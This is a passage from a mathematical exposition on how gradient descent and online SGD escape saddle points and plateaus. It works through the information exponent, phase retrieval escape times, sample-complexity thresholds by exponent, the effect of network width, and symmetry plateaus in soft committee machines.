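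The exponent also depends on the learner. If the learner uses a different function from the target, with Hermite coefficients bⱼ, each cⱼ² in front of a power of m becomes cⱼbⱼ. Ben Arous and colleagues give several examples of what can go wrong. With a loss of −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, the overlap grows from a random start but stops at 1/√2, where the loss is lowest. If the coefficient of m² in the loss is positive, the equator becomes a local minimum and the learner doesn't escape. And if the learner outputs w·x while the label is (w*·x)² − 1, the loss is the same for every w, so its gradient is zero.

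### One equation for the overlap

Let η be small and let t be η times the number of steps, so that training becomes a continuous motion. On the sphere, w moves along the part of w* that is perpendicular to w. That part has squared length 1 − m², and the overlap follows

dm/dt = −L′(m)(1 − m²),

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to m. As in phase retrieval, d enters only through the starting overlap. If the target is a single Hermite polynomial hₖ, the loss is 1 − mᵏ and the equation becomes

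dm/dt = k mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²), starting from m = 1/√d.

We can measure escape by the time at which m² reaches ½, when w is at an angle of 45° to w*.

For k = 1, the equation is dm/dt = 1 − m². Its solution is m = tanh(t + t₀), where the starting point determines the constant t₀. For any large d, m² reaches ½ at t ≈ 0.88.

For k = 2, the time derivative of ln(m²/(1 − m²)) is exactly 4, so m²/(1 − m²) grows as e⁴ᵗ from its initial value of 1/(d − 1). It reaches 1, where m² = ½, at time ln(d − 1)/4.

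For k of 3 or more, we can ignore the factor 1 − m² while m is small. The quantity 1/mᵏ⁻² then falls at the constant rate k(k − 2). It starts at d⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ² and has to fall to about 1, so the escape time is approximately

d⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ² / (k(k − 2)).

This is √d/3 for k = 3 and d/8 for k = 4. The table uses the full equation, including the factor 1 − m².

| d | Time for k = 2 | Time for k = 3 | Time for k = 4 |
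|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.15 | 3.12 | 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 33.2 | 1,251 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.45 | 333 | 125,001 |

Dividing these times by η gives the number of steps. Increasing d a hundredfold adds 1.15 to the time for k = 2, and multiplies it by about 10 for k = 3 and about 100 for k = 4.

The difference comes from the overlap's growth rate relative to its size. For k = 2, this rate is 2 at any small overlap, so each doubling takes the same time. For k = 3, it is 3m, which is 0.003 at m = 0.001 and rises only as the overlap grows. The first doubling takes half of the total time for k = 3 and three quarters for k = 4. Runs with k = 3 or 4 therefore spend most of their time at tiny overlaps, then climb the rest of the way quickly.

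A larger initial overlap helps much more when k is large. By the same calculation, raising it from d⁻¹ᐟ² to d⁻¹ᐟ⁴ reduces the time from order d to order √d for k = 4, but only halves the time for k = 2.

If the target is cₖhₖ, gradient descent moves cₖ² times as fast. For z³ − 3z, cₖ² = 6, so the time at d = 1,000,000 is about 56 instead of 333. Multiplying the labels and the learner's output by a constant has the same effect as changing the step size.

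The information exponent describes how escape time scales as d grows, so it can be a poor guide at a fixed d if the leading coefficient is tiny. Suppose that c₂² = 0.001 and c₃² = 1. The exponent is 2, but at d = 10,000 the escape time is about 32, nearly the same as the 33 it would be without the quadratic term. The quadratic term makes a large difference only in much higher dimensions. At d = 10¹⁰, it reduces the time from about 33,000 to about 2,100.

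### The time for phase retrieval

Phase retrieval has k = 2 and c₂² = 2, so the equation is dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²). The ratio m²/(1 − m²) now grows like e⁸ᵗ, and m² reaches ½ at time

ln(d − 1)/8.

The time to leave the flat region is 0.57 at d = 100, 1.15 at d = 10,000 and 1.73 at d = 1,000,000. With η = 0.05, these times correspond to roughly 12, 23 and 35 steps.

The answer is the same if the length of w can change. At every length, the growth rate of the component along w* exceeds that of the perpendicular component by 4, so the ratio of the first to the second grows exactly like e⁴ᵗ, as it does on the sphere. The early adjustment of the length therefore doesn't affect how fast the direction changes.

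Arnaboldi and colleagues obtained a similar formula for online SGD. As the step size tends to zero, their time for the loss to fall by a fraction T becomes ln(Td + 1 − T)/8. At T = ½ this is about 0.09 less than the exact value, because they assume that the overlap keeps growing at its initial rate and ignore the slowdown near the end.

The escape time can be averaged over random starts in two ways. The first puts the average initial value of m², 1/d, into the formula, and the second averages the escape times of the individual starts. The second average is always at least as long because the escape time depends on the logarithm of m², so a start with m² below average adds more time than a start equally far above average saves. In phase retrieval the difference is about 0.16 in high dimensions, or 9% at d = 1,000,000.

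An unlucky start delays gradient descent far more when k is larger. One start in ten has an overlap below an eighth of 1/√d. Compared with a start at 1/√d, such a start adds at least 0.52 to the time for phase retrieval, and takes at least about eight times as long for k = 3 and 64 times as long for k = 4. For k = 4, the average time over all random starts is infinite, because the rare starts extremely close to the equator take so long that they dominate the average.

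### Starting on the wrong side

The overlap is negative in half of all random starts. This makes no difference if k is even. The equation is the same on both sides of the equator, so the overlap goes to −1 instead of 1, and for a pure hₖ of even degree, −w* is as good a solution as w*.

For k = 3, the equation is dm/dt = 3m²(1 − m²), and the right side is positive whether m is positive or negative. A positive overlap therefore grows away from zero, while a negative one rises towards zero but never reaches it, because its speed falls with the square of the remaining distance. A run that starts with a negative overlap therefore stays on the loss plateau forever. From m = −1/√d, the overlap after time t is about −1/(√d + 3t). At d = 10,000, it takes a time of about 33 to go from −0.01 to −0.005, and about twice as long to halve again.

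The same thing happens for every odd k of 3 or more. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore state their results for starts with a positive overlap. Running gradient descent from both w and −w solves the problem, because their overlaps have opposite signs and one of the two runs always starts with a positive overlap. The problem doesn't arise for k = 1, because the speed at m = 0 is 1, so a run that starts with a negative overlap passes through the equator.

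This failure is consistent with the theorem of Lee and colleagues, which requires strict saddles. For k = 3 the equator has no direction of negative curvature, so it isn't a strict saddle, and gradient descent converges to it from half of all starts.

### Why the general theorems stop at k = 2

At m = 0, the loss 1 − mᵏ has a second derivative of −2 if k = 2 and 0 if k is larger. The equator is therefore a strict saddle for k = 2, so the escape time is logarithmic in 1/m. For k of 3 or more, all d − 1 curvatures along the sphere vanish at the equator, so the saddle is degenerate.

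Without negative curvature, the general guarantees are of little use. Lee and colleagues note that checking whether such a degenerate point is a local minimum is computationally hard in the worst case, even for polynomials of degree four. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues still applies to the loss for k = 3, but the equator satisfies their criterion for a local minimum exactly, because the slope and curvature there are both zero. A random start has a slope of about 3/d and a downward curvature of about 6/√d at most, so it also satisfies the criterion unless ε is as small as order 1/d. With such an ε, the bound on the number of steps grows like d², while the actual time grows like √d.

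Random pushes don't change this. A push of length r in a random direction changes the overlap by about r/√d, which is no more than a fresh random start gives. That is enough for gradient descent when k = 2, but when k = 4 it still takes time of order d to leave the flat region.

Recent results still don't cover flat saddles. The convergence guarantee of Dragomir and colleagues requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at every stationary point to be at least a fixed distance from zero, so it excludes degenerate saddles and even the equator of phase retrieval, which has d − 2 flat directions.

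### The same time with a finite training set

Chen and colleagues first proved in 2018 that the escape time for phase retrieval is still of order log d when gradient descent uses a finite training set instead of the population loss. With a small constant step size and random starting weights, gradient descent comes within a fixed distance of w* or −w* in at most order log d steps, after which the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The theorem requires the training set size n to be at least a constant times d log¹³ n, and they expect that a more refined proof would reduce the power of the logarithm.

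Their proof starts from the population equations for the components of w along w* and perpendicular to it, then estimates how much a finite sample changes them. If the weights were independent of the data, the error in the gradient along w* would be about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to the overlap, which is initially about 1/√d, so the error is negligible once n is larger than d by enough logarithmic factors.

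Full-batch gradient descent is hard to analyse because it reuses the same examples at every step, so the weights depend on them from the first step onwards. At some weight vectors, the gradient error has constant size, which would swamp an overlap of 1/√d. Chen and colleagues show that gradient descent stays away from these vectors by comparing the real run with hypothetical ones. In one set of these runs, each run leaves out a single training example. In another run, the component of every input along w* has a random sign. The labels stay the same because they depend only on the square of that component.

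Each imaginary run is independent of part of the data and stays extremely close to the real run. The real weights are therefore nearly independent of any single example and of the signs, so the error in the gradient stays about as small as it would be with fresh data at every step.

The proof also shows that gradient descent needs no random pushes to escape the saddles here. After a constant number of steps, in which the length of w adjusts, the weights move steadily away from the saddles. The theorem assumes that w starts with a length close to that of w*. This is easy to arrange even when the length of w* is unknown, because the average label estimates its square.

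## How many examples does stochastic gradient descent need to leave?

Online SGD uses one new example per step, so the number of steps it stalls for is also the number of examples it uses in that time. The escape times so far assumed that the weights follow the gradient of the population loss, but a single example gives a very poor estimate of that gradient. In phase retrieval with d = 1,000,000, the population gradient at a typical random start has a component of about 0.004 towards w*. The gradient from one example has an error of about 7 in that direction and about 7,000 across all directions combined. These errors have to average out over many examples while the overlap with w* is still tiny.

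### The theorem

Ben Arous and colleagues calculated how many examples online SGD on the sphere needs to leave the saddle for each information exponent k, with step size η = δ/d. We write the number of examples as n = αd, so α is the number of examples per input dimension.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The population loss depends on w only through the overlap m and falls all the way from m = 0 to m = 1. With unlimited data, gradient descent would then find w* from any start with a positive overlap.
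- The error in a single-example gradient has a component along w* whose variance stays bounded as d grows, and the length of the whole error is at most of order √d. The exact condition limits a moment slightly above the fourth, which rules out very heavy tails.

Gaussian inputs and squared error satisfy both if the learner uses the same function g as the target and its derivative grows no faster than a polynomial. Much of the earlier theory assumed that the slope and curvature of the loss have bounds that don't depend on d. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that this fails even for linear regression, where the slope and curvature grow in proportion to d.

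The run starts at a random point with a positive overlap. What happens as d grows depends on the number of examples:

| Information exponent | SGD succeeds if n grows faster than | SGD fails if n grows more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | d | d |
| k = 2 | d (log d)² | d log d |
| k ≥ 3 | dᵏ⁻¹ (log d)² | dᵏ⁻¹ |

Success means that the final overlap tends to 1, and failure means that even the largest overlap during the run tends to 0. Success requires a step size δ well below 1/√α, but large enough for the overlap to grow before the examples run out. The failure results hold for any bounded δ if k is 1 or 2, and for δ up to order 1/√α if k is larger.

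For k = 2, the two thresholds differ by a factor of log d. Ben Arous and colleagues expect the lower one to be correct in a closely related problem. Tan and Vershynin independently proved that order d log d examples are enough when the label is |w*·x|, even without rescaling the weights.

For k = 1, a fixed number of examples per dimension gives weak recovery but may not bring the overlap with w* close to 1. Suppose the examples are Gaussian vectors with mean w* and unit variance in each coordinate. The average of αd examples has an overlap of about √(α/(1 + α)) with w*, which is 0.95 for α = 10 and tends to 1 only if α keeps growing.

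The theorem also covers problems without labels. Finding the direction of largest variance in a stream of data has k = 2, and so does finding the centres w* and −w* of two equally common Gaussian clusters. If one cluster is more common, k drops to 1 because the average of the data then points along w*.

### Where the thresholds come from

Near the equator, one step changes the overlap by approximately

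(δ/d) c mᵏ⁻¹ − (δ/d) ξ.

The first term comes from the gradient of the population loss, and c is a positive constant. In the second term, ξ is the error in the single-example gradient along w*. This error has mean zero and a variance that doesn't grow with d.

Because each example is new, its error averages to zero whatever happened before, so the errors partly cancel. After n steps their sum has a typical size of √n. With n = αd, the accumulated noise in the overlap is about

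(δ/d) √(αd) = δ√α/√d.

The starting overlap is about 1/√d, and the noise stays below it only if δ is at most about 1/√α.

Without the noise, the overlap follows the equation from the previous section with t = δn/d = αδ. Leaving takes a time t of order 1 for k = 1, order log d for k = 2, and order d⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ² for larger k. The noise limits αδ to about √α, so for k of 3 or more, √α must be at least about d⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ². The smallest such α is of order dᵏ⁻², which gives n of order dᵏ⁻¹ and a step size η of about d⁻ᵏᐟ².

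A shorter argument gives the same answer. At a random start, each example contributes a pull of about d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² and an error of about 1. Over n examples, the pull adds up to n d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² and the error to √n. These are equal when n = dᵏ⁻¹. For k of 3 or more, the examples needed for later doublings of the overlap at most double this total. For k = 2, there are about ½ log₂ d doublings, each needing about the same number of examples, which gives the factor log d.

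| k | Step size η | Examples needed | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/d | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 1/d | d log d | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | d⁻³ᐟ² | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | d⁻² | d³ | 10¹² |

These figures omit constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithms. Storing the inputs for the last row at four bytes per number would take 40 petabytes.

Noise also shrinks the overlap through the rescaling. Most of a single-example gradient is error perpendicular to w, with a length of order √d. A step of length δ/√d in that direction lengthens w by a fraction of order δ²/d, and rescaling then shrinks the overlap by the same fraction. For k = 2, the pull changes the overlap by a fixed fraction of order δ/d per step, so it outweighs the shrinkage at every overlap as long as δ is below some constant. For larger k, the pull changes the overlap by a smaller fraction when the overlap is small, so δ has to shrink with d.

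The derivation also explains the extra logarithm in the success result for k = 2. Keeping the total noise below 1/√d requires δ to be at most 1/√α, while the pull requires αδ to be at least log d. Together, these conditions require α to be at least (log d)². But the noise doesn't need to stay that small for the whole run, because errors that arrive after the overlap has grown do little harm. With δ held constant, d log d examples are enough, as the exact calculation for phase retrieval below shows.

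During the search phase, the noise is about as large as the overlap, so the proof can't show that the overlap follows a particular curve. Ben Arous and colleagues instead prove that, with high probability, the overlap stays above half its starting value plus a fixed fraction of the pull accumulated so far. This lower bound implies that the run reaches a constant overlap on the same timescale as the noiseless equation. To prove the failure results, they split the run wherever the overlap changes sign and bound its growth on each positive stretch.

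### How much of the data goes into the search

Once the overlap has reached a fixed value, order d further examples are enough to bring it close to 1 for any k, provided the step size is of order 1/d. The search needs smaller steps when k is 3 or more, and with those steps the descent takes order d/δ examples, which is still a vanishing fraction of the total. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, also treat weak recovery as the bottleneck, after which about d more examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

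So the share of data used in the search phase tends to 100% as d grows whenever k is 2 or more, though very slowly for k = 2. In the noiseless equation with a fixed step size, the search phase (until m² reaches ½) takes 67% of the time needed to reach m² = 0.99 when k = 2 and d = 10,000, and 75% when d = 1,000,000. For k = 3, it already takes 98% at d = 10,000.

Ben Arous and colleagues' simulations of z³ − 3z at d = 3000 show how much the starting point matters when k = 3. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly with 500 examples per dimension. Runs that started at random had 30,000 examples per dimension, or 90 million in total, and nearly all of them went into the search.

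### Could larger steps do better?

For k of 3 or more, the failure result applies only to small steps. If δ is merely bounded, the argument of Ben Arous and colleagues rules out success only up to about dᵏᐟ² examples, the number SGD would need if it could take steps of order 1/d without noise. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this leaves the range between 10⁶ and 10⁸ examples unresolved. The result also depends on rescaling the weights after every step, which practical training doesn't do.

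Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, remove both restrictions for a different loss. They study ordinary SGD with one fresh example per step, no rescaling, and step sizes up to about 1/√d. The learner is a network with one hidden layer, whose width can be any fixed power of d. Its activation function has a bounded derivative, like the rectified linear unit and the sigmoid. The target is bounded, and the loss is the correlation loss, which is the negative of the label times the prediction. They prove that the loss stays close to its starting value for dᵏ⁻¹ steps, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on k.

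For a single unit, the gradient on example i is a number aᵢ times the input xᵢ, so after n steps the weights are w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ). If a₁, …, aₙ were constants, the weights would follow a random walk with Gaussian steps. The component of w along w* would grow like √n, but so would each of the other d − 1 components. The direction of w would therefore stay random, and its overlap with w* would stay at about 1/√d for any step size.

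In real training, each a depends on the current example and on all the earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir show that the random-walk picture still holds as long as rare, very large values of a don't dominate, which they measure by comparing the largest possible value of a² with its average. They prove that the overlap then stays near 1/√d for about 1/ψ² steps, where ψ bounds the population gradient at that overlap. For a target with information exponent k, ψ is of order d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ², so this is again about dᵏ⁻¹ steps.

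Phase retrieval with squared units falls outside this result, since the square has an unbounded derivative and produces unbounded labels.

The same paper shows that the information exponent alone can be misleading. Its example is the target sin(u·x), where the hidden vector u has length √d. The information exponent is 1, which suggests that SGD needs on the order of d examples. But if z is the component of x along u, the target is sin(√d z), and its first Hermite coefficient is √d e⁻ᵈᐟ². The slope that should guide training is therefore exponentially small. With steps of at most 1/d, SGD makes almost no progress for at least exp(d¹ᐟ³) steps, or about 10⁴³ at d = 1,000,000, even if the network uses sine units. The thresholds by k don't apply here because they assume a target function that stays fixed while d grows.

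### An exact count for phase retrieval

For phase retrieval, the constants are known as well. Arnaboldi and colleagues write the step size as η = γ/d and add Gaussian noise of variance Δ to the labels. When d is large, the overlap follows

dm/dt = m [4(1 − 6γ)(1 − m²) − 2γΔ], with t = γn/d.

The terms with γ inside the brackets come from the rescaling, and removing them gives the equation for the population loss. At m = 0, the error of the unit's prediction is (w·x)² − (w*·x)² plus the label noise, and the gradient is twice this error times (w·x)x. Its squared length averages 4d(15 − 6 + 3 + Δ), where 15, 6 and 3 come from the moments of the independent standard Gaussians w·x and w*·x. Rescaling therefore reduces the overlap by a fraction 2(12 + Δ)γ²/d at each step, which is half the squared step length.

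Near the equator, the overlap therefore grows per example by the fraction

[4γ − 2(12 + Δ)γ²]/d.

The overlap's growth rate is largest at γ = 1/(12 + Δ) and drops to zero at twice that value. Without label noise, the best γ is 1/12, and the overlap then doubles about every 4.2d examples. Growth stops at γ = 1/6, which matches the 1/(6d) bound on the step size.

Arnaboldi and colleagues' exit time ends when the excess loss, meaning the loss above the label-noise floor, has fallen by a fraction T. With T = 0.1 and no label noise, the loss falls from 2 to 1.8 and the overlap reaches about 0.32. For a general step size and noise level, the exit time is

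t = ln(Td + 1 − T) / [8(1 − 6γ) − 4γΔ].

The annealed exit time, a term from statistical physics, starts from the average value of m² and contains the term ln(Td + 1 − T). The quenched exit time is the average over individual starts. It replaces that term with the average of ln(Td/μ + 1 − T), where μ is the square of a standard Gaussian number.

Multiplying t by d/γ gives the number of examples. At the best step size, the annealed count is

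n = (12 + Δ)/4 · d ln(Td + 1 − T),

or 3d ln(Td + 1 − T) without label noise. For T = 0.1, the counts are:

| d | Annealed count | Quenched count | Quenched count per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 51,000 | 63,000 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 million | 3.1 million | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.5 million | 38.3 million | 38 |

When d is large, the two counts differ by about 3.8d examples. Assuming a constant growth rate makes both about 0.3d too small. Any method needs order d examples for phase retrieval, so online SGD needs more than the minimum by a logarithmic factor. Training that reuses examples can sometimes avoid this factor. Kovačević and colleagues note that it is hard to prove the factor necessary for every batch size and step-size schedule. With a constant step size and one example per step, there is little room to avoid it, because in the equation any γ above 1/6 makes the overlap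 shrink.

A poorly chosen step size can increase the number of examples needed by more than the logarithmic factor does. A γ of 0.15, which is 10% below the limit, requires 2.8 times as many examples as the best value. A γ of one tenth the best value requires 5.3 times as many, or about 110 per dimension at d = 3000. That would be enough to explain why the random-start runs of Ben Arous and colleagues at that dimension used most of their 100 examples per dimension.

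Label noise slows the escape only moderately. Noise with variance Δ = 2, the same as the variance of the noiseless label, raises the annealed count by 17%, and the count doubles at Δ = 12.

Label noise does more harm at the end of the run. With a constant step size, the excess loss settles at γΔ/(1 − 6γ). At the best step size for escaping, this equals Δ/(6 + Δ). For Δ = 2 it is 0.25, an eighth of the starting value, and the overlap levels off at about 0.94. To get closer to w*, the step size has to shrink after the escape.

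Adding hidden units changes the count only by a constant factor, according to Arnaboldi and colleagues.

### Does the noise help?

The exit-time formulas ignore the randomness of the individual gradients. To test whether this matters, Arnaboldi and colleagues derived a second equation that includes a random term proportional to √(γ/d) and compared it with simulated runs at d = 3000, all from the same starting weights. The runs spread out around the noiseless curve, and the second equation reproduced the spread, but the exit time hardly changed. They concluded that the randomness doesn't help SGD leave the flat region.

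Their equation also shows why the effect is small. Near the equator, the overlap at time t is the starting overlap plus an accumulated random displacement, all multiplied by the same exponential growth factor. Early errors matter most, because later ones have less time to grow. The variance of the displacement settles at

γ(12 + Δ) / ([2 − γ(12 + Δ)] d).

At the best step size, the noise in stochastic gradient descent adds a total variance of exactly 1/d, whatever the level of label noise. It therefore acts like a second random start added to the first. Half of this variance builds up within the first 2.1d examples.

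Averaged over all random starts, this second displacement reduces the number of examples needed by 3d ln 2, or about 2.1d, because it helps runs that start unusually close to the equator escape. At d = 3000 the reduction is about a tenth of the quenched count. For a run that starts with an overlap of exactly 1/√d, the noise adds about 1.25d examples on average, since it sometimes cancels part of that overlap. Both effects become negligible next to 3d ln d as d grows.

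A start at exactly m = 0 is the exception, because the noiseless equation then keeps the overlap at zero forever. With noise, the run does leave, and at the best step size it needs about 63,000 examples on average at d = 3000, the same number the quenched formula gives for a random start. Arnaboldi and colleagues remark that nobody could choose such a start without already knowing w*. But the same problem appears if we let d go to infinity before training begins, because the starting overlap of 1/√d then becomes zero. The formulas avoid this by keeping d finite in the starting overlap.

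SGD isn't guaranteed to escape from m = 0 for every loss. The assumptions of Ben Arous and colleagues put an upper bound on the noise along w* but no lower bound, so they allow a loss with no noise in that direction at m = 0, and SGD would then stay on the equator. For labels |w*·x|, Tan and Vershynin's proof covers every starting point, including m = 0.

This fits the theorems in which random perturbations help gradient descent. The perturbations of Jin and colleagues save many steps when earlier saddles have left the weights with almost no component along the direction that leads down from the next one. In phase retrieval, a random start already provides that component, so a perturbation adds little, though it can substitute for a random start when there isn't one.

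For k of 3 or more, the noise increases the number of examples SGD needs, because it forces SGD to take steps much smaller than 1/d. At k = 3 and d = 10,000, the number rises from about 10⁶ to about 10⁸. Changes to the algorithm, such as averaging gradients over a smoothed version of the loss, can undo part of this increase. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) shows that Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise deliberately added at every step, can still recover the hidden direction.

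## Does a wider network leave sooner, and why can it stall again?

A single unit takes a long time to leave the flat region because its starting overlap is only about 1/√d. A network with p hidden units starts with p random overlaps, and one of them could be much larger than the rest. In phase retrieval, though, extra units reduce the number of examples needed only by a constant factor, so the log d factor remains. A network can also stall a second time because all its units have found the same useful direction.

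### The luckiest of p units

The chance that a random overlap is larger than t in size is at most about exp(−dt²/2). The largest of p overlaps is therefore close to the value of t at which this chance is 1/p, which is

√(2 ln p / d).

For p = 1,000 this gives 3.7/√d, slightly above the true median of 3.4/√d. While all the overlaps are small, the units hardly affect each other's directions, so the best unit follows the one-unit equation. The table shows how long that unit takes at d = 1,000,000 on the population loss.

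| Units p | Median of the largest overlap | Time for phase retrieval | Time for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67/√d | 1.83 | 275,000 |
| 10 | 1.83/√d | 1.58 | 37,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.39/√d | 1.42 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96/√d | 1.33 | 5,100 |

For phase retrieval, using a million units shortens the escape time by about a quarter. Halving it would take a starting overlap of about d⁻¹ᐟ⁴, which requires around exp(√d/2) units, or 5 × 10²¹ even at d = 10,000. A lucky start helps more for k = 4, where the time falls in proportion to 1/ln p, but it still grows linearly with d. Width also helps when k is odd and at least 3. A unit that starts with a negative overlap then never escapes, but the chance that all of ten units do so is only 1 in 1,024.

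One aligned unit doesn't lower the loss much if the network averages the outputs of a thousand units, because the loss depends on all of them together.

### What width gains in phase retrieval

Arnaboldi and colleagues extended their exit-time formula to a network that averages the outputs (w_j·x)² of p units, each with weights of length 1. At the best step size, their annealed formula gives

n = ¼ (2 + 2/p + 8/p² + Δ) · d · ln[(p + 1)(Td + 1 − T)/(2p)]

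examples, where Δ is the variance of the label noise and T is the fraction by which the excess loss has to fall. With p = 1 this is the one-unit count. The table uses T = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000.

| Units p | Examples without label noise | Examples with Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5 million | 40.3 million |
| 2 | 14.0 million | 19.6 million |
| 10 | 6.2 million | 11.7 million |
| 100 | 5.5 million | 10.9 million |
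| unlimited | 5.4 million | 10.8 million |

As d grows, the ratio of the first row to the last approaches (12 + Δ)/(2 + Δ), which is 6 without label noise and 3.5 for Δ = 2. Ten units already give most of this gain.

A wider network can leave sooner because its gradients are less noisy, which allows larger steps. The size of a single-example gradient depends on the average of the squared error times (w_j·x)². For a single unit this average is 12 + Δ, partly because the error includes the unit's own output, which is large when w_j·x is large. A very wide network predicts close to 1 for every example near the start, so its error is 1 − (w*·x)² plus label noise. This error is independent of w_j·x, and the average falls to 2 + Δ. The pull on each unit towards w* doesn't change, so the step size per unit can be up to six times larger, but the overlap still has to grow from 1/√d.

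In simulations of online SGD averaged over many random starts, the annealed and quenched formulas gave the same result for wide networks. Each unit's random start matters less in a wide network because the loss depends on the sum of the squared overlaps.

These formulas assume that the second-layer weights, which multiply the units' outputs, are fixed at 1. Arnaboldi and colleagues also ran simulations at d = 1000 in which SGD trained these weights too. They tracked the largest overlap instead of the loss because the second layer quickly adapts to the random first layer, which changes the loss without finding w*. With both 20 and 50 units, the largest overlap grew in nearly the same way around the exit time whether or not the second layer was trainable, and the runs differed clearly only later. These simulations cover only two widths at one dimension and are not a proof.

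### Targets with several quadratic units

With a single hidden direction, any extra units are redundant. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) examines whether width helps more when there are several hidden directions. Each label is the average of the input's squared projections onto p* perpendicular directions w*₁, w*₂ and so on. The learner averages the squared projections onto its own p weight vectors, whose lengths are free to change, and trains by online SGD.

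The lengths settle first, as they do for a single unit. Each squared length goes to p/(p + 2), which is 1/3 for one unit and close to 1 for many. On the plateau that follows, the overlap of each unit with each target direction grows exponentially. For half the squared error, the rate is 4/(p p*) per unit of time t, where t is again the step size times the number of steps. The units' overlaps with one another shrink at a rate of 8/(p(p + 2)). (The paper's summary formula gives this second rate a plus sign, but its full equations make it negative.)

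The factor 1/p comes from averaging the outputs, and a step size proportional to p cancels it. Bocchi and colleagues solved their equations numerically for p* = 3 and found that the best step size does grow linearly with p. If t now counts the step size divided by p, the loss falls from its plateau value by the fraction

(2/d) · (exp(8t/p*) − 1) / (1/p* + 1/(p + 2)).

The learner's width p appears only in the denominator. Solving for t with p* = 3 and d = 1,000,000 shows that the loss falls by a tenth only about 5% sooner with unlimited units than with three. The number of target directions matters much more. The time is nearly proportional to p* because each direction contributes only a fraction 1/p* of the label and pulls correspondingly less. The formula assumes very small steps, so it leaves out gradient noise, which is why the factor of 6 from Arnaboldi and colleagues doesn't appear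 in it.

Bocchi and colleagues checked the equations behind this formula by comparing the equations' solution with the average of ten simulated runs, with d = 10,000, p = 6 and p* = 3. The overlaps, lengths and errors all followed the predicted curves closely. The escape formula also assumes that the overlaps keep growing at their initial rate until the loss falls.

The curvature at the plateau hardly depends on width either. The ratio of downhill to flat directions is p*/(d − p* − p/2 − ½), where p is the number of units. With d = 10,000 and p* = 3, the ratio is 0.00030 for six units and 0.00032 for a thousand.

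When p* is larger than 1, rotating this learner's units among themselves leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so a continuous family of weights fits the labels perfectly. The units therefore don't have to match individual target directions. With most other activation functions, the individual directions matter.

### When all the units learn the same feature

A soft committee machine adds up the outputs of its hidden units, each applying an S-shaped function to its projection w_j·x. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla analysed online SGD on such a network, with labels produced by another committee machine. They found that the loss drops, stays on a long plateau and then drops again, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. According to *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), the plateau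 also appears in full-batch training.

The S-shaped function has information exponent 1, so even at a random start the gradient pulls every unit strongly towards the sum of the target's weight vectors. The network stalls after all the units have turned in that direction and its predictions have improved a great deal, so this stall is not mediocrity.

*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) gives the exact plateau for p* perpendicular target units of length 1. Every learner unit has squared length 1/(2p* − 1) and an overlap (cosine similarity) of 1/√p* with each target unit. For two target units, the length is 0.58 and the overlap is 0.71, whatever the value of d. By the paper's formula, the plateau loss for two target units is 3.5% of the loss from always predicting zero, and it rises to 4.5% for a very large number of target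 units.

The stall comes from symmetry. Two units with the same weights receive the same gradient, so gradient descent cannot separate them. If their weights differ slightly, the gradient that pulls them apart is proportional to the difference.

Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, derived the equation for a learner and a target with two units each. Let λ be the angle between the learner's two weight vectors and κ the angle between the target's. If all four vectors lie in one plane and λ is small, then

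dλ/dt = c λ sin²κ.

For perpendicular target units of length 1 and a loss of half the squared error, their expression for c equals 0.066, so λ grows exponentially, like the overlap in phase retrieval.

At a random start, the learner's two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they differ a lot, but almost all of that difference lies in directions that have nothing to do with the target. The part that distinguishes one target unit from the other is the component along w*₁ − w*₂, which is of order 1/√d like any component of a random vector. The early collapse onto the average direction doesn't remove this dependence on d. Growing from 1/√d to a size of order 1 at a rate of 0.066 takes a time of about

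ln(√d)/0.066 ≈ 7.6 ln d,

or roughly 70 at d = 10,000 and 105 at d = 1,000,000.

Similar target units make the plateau longer. The growth rate at κ = 30° is about 4.3 times smaller than at 90°. Inoue and colleagues also simulated the network at d = 1000 from unrestricted random starts and saw the same behaviour as in their equations.

*Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2024) uses a formula for the plateau length with more units, which Biehl and co-workers derived heuristically in 1996. The formula multiplies the escape time τ, the time in which small differences grow by a factor of e, by a sum that contains ½ ln d. If the network divides its output by √p*, where p* is the number of target units, the paper's expression for τ gives about 30 for two target units and 660 for ten, then grows like p*². The formula also contains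 the logarithm of the starting weights' variance, so smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau.

Extra learner units don't shorten the plateau here. Richert and colleagues compared learners of different widths p on a target with two units. The plateau had the same height for every width, and its length grew in proportion to p. When they increased the step size in proportion to p, the learning curves coincided.

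### Plateaus from smaller networks

When units in a network have become copies of each other, a smaller network could compute the same function. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, call such a network reducible and call the sets of such weights singular regions. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari had earlier proposed that these regions cause plateaus.

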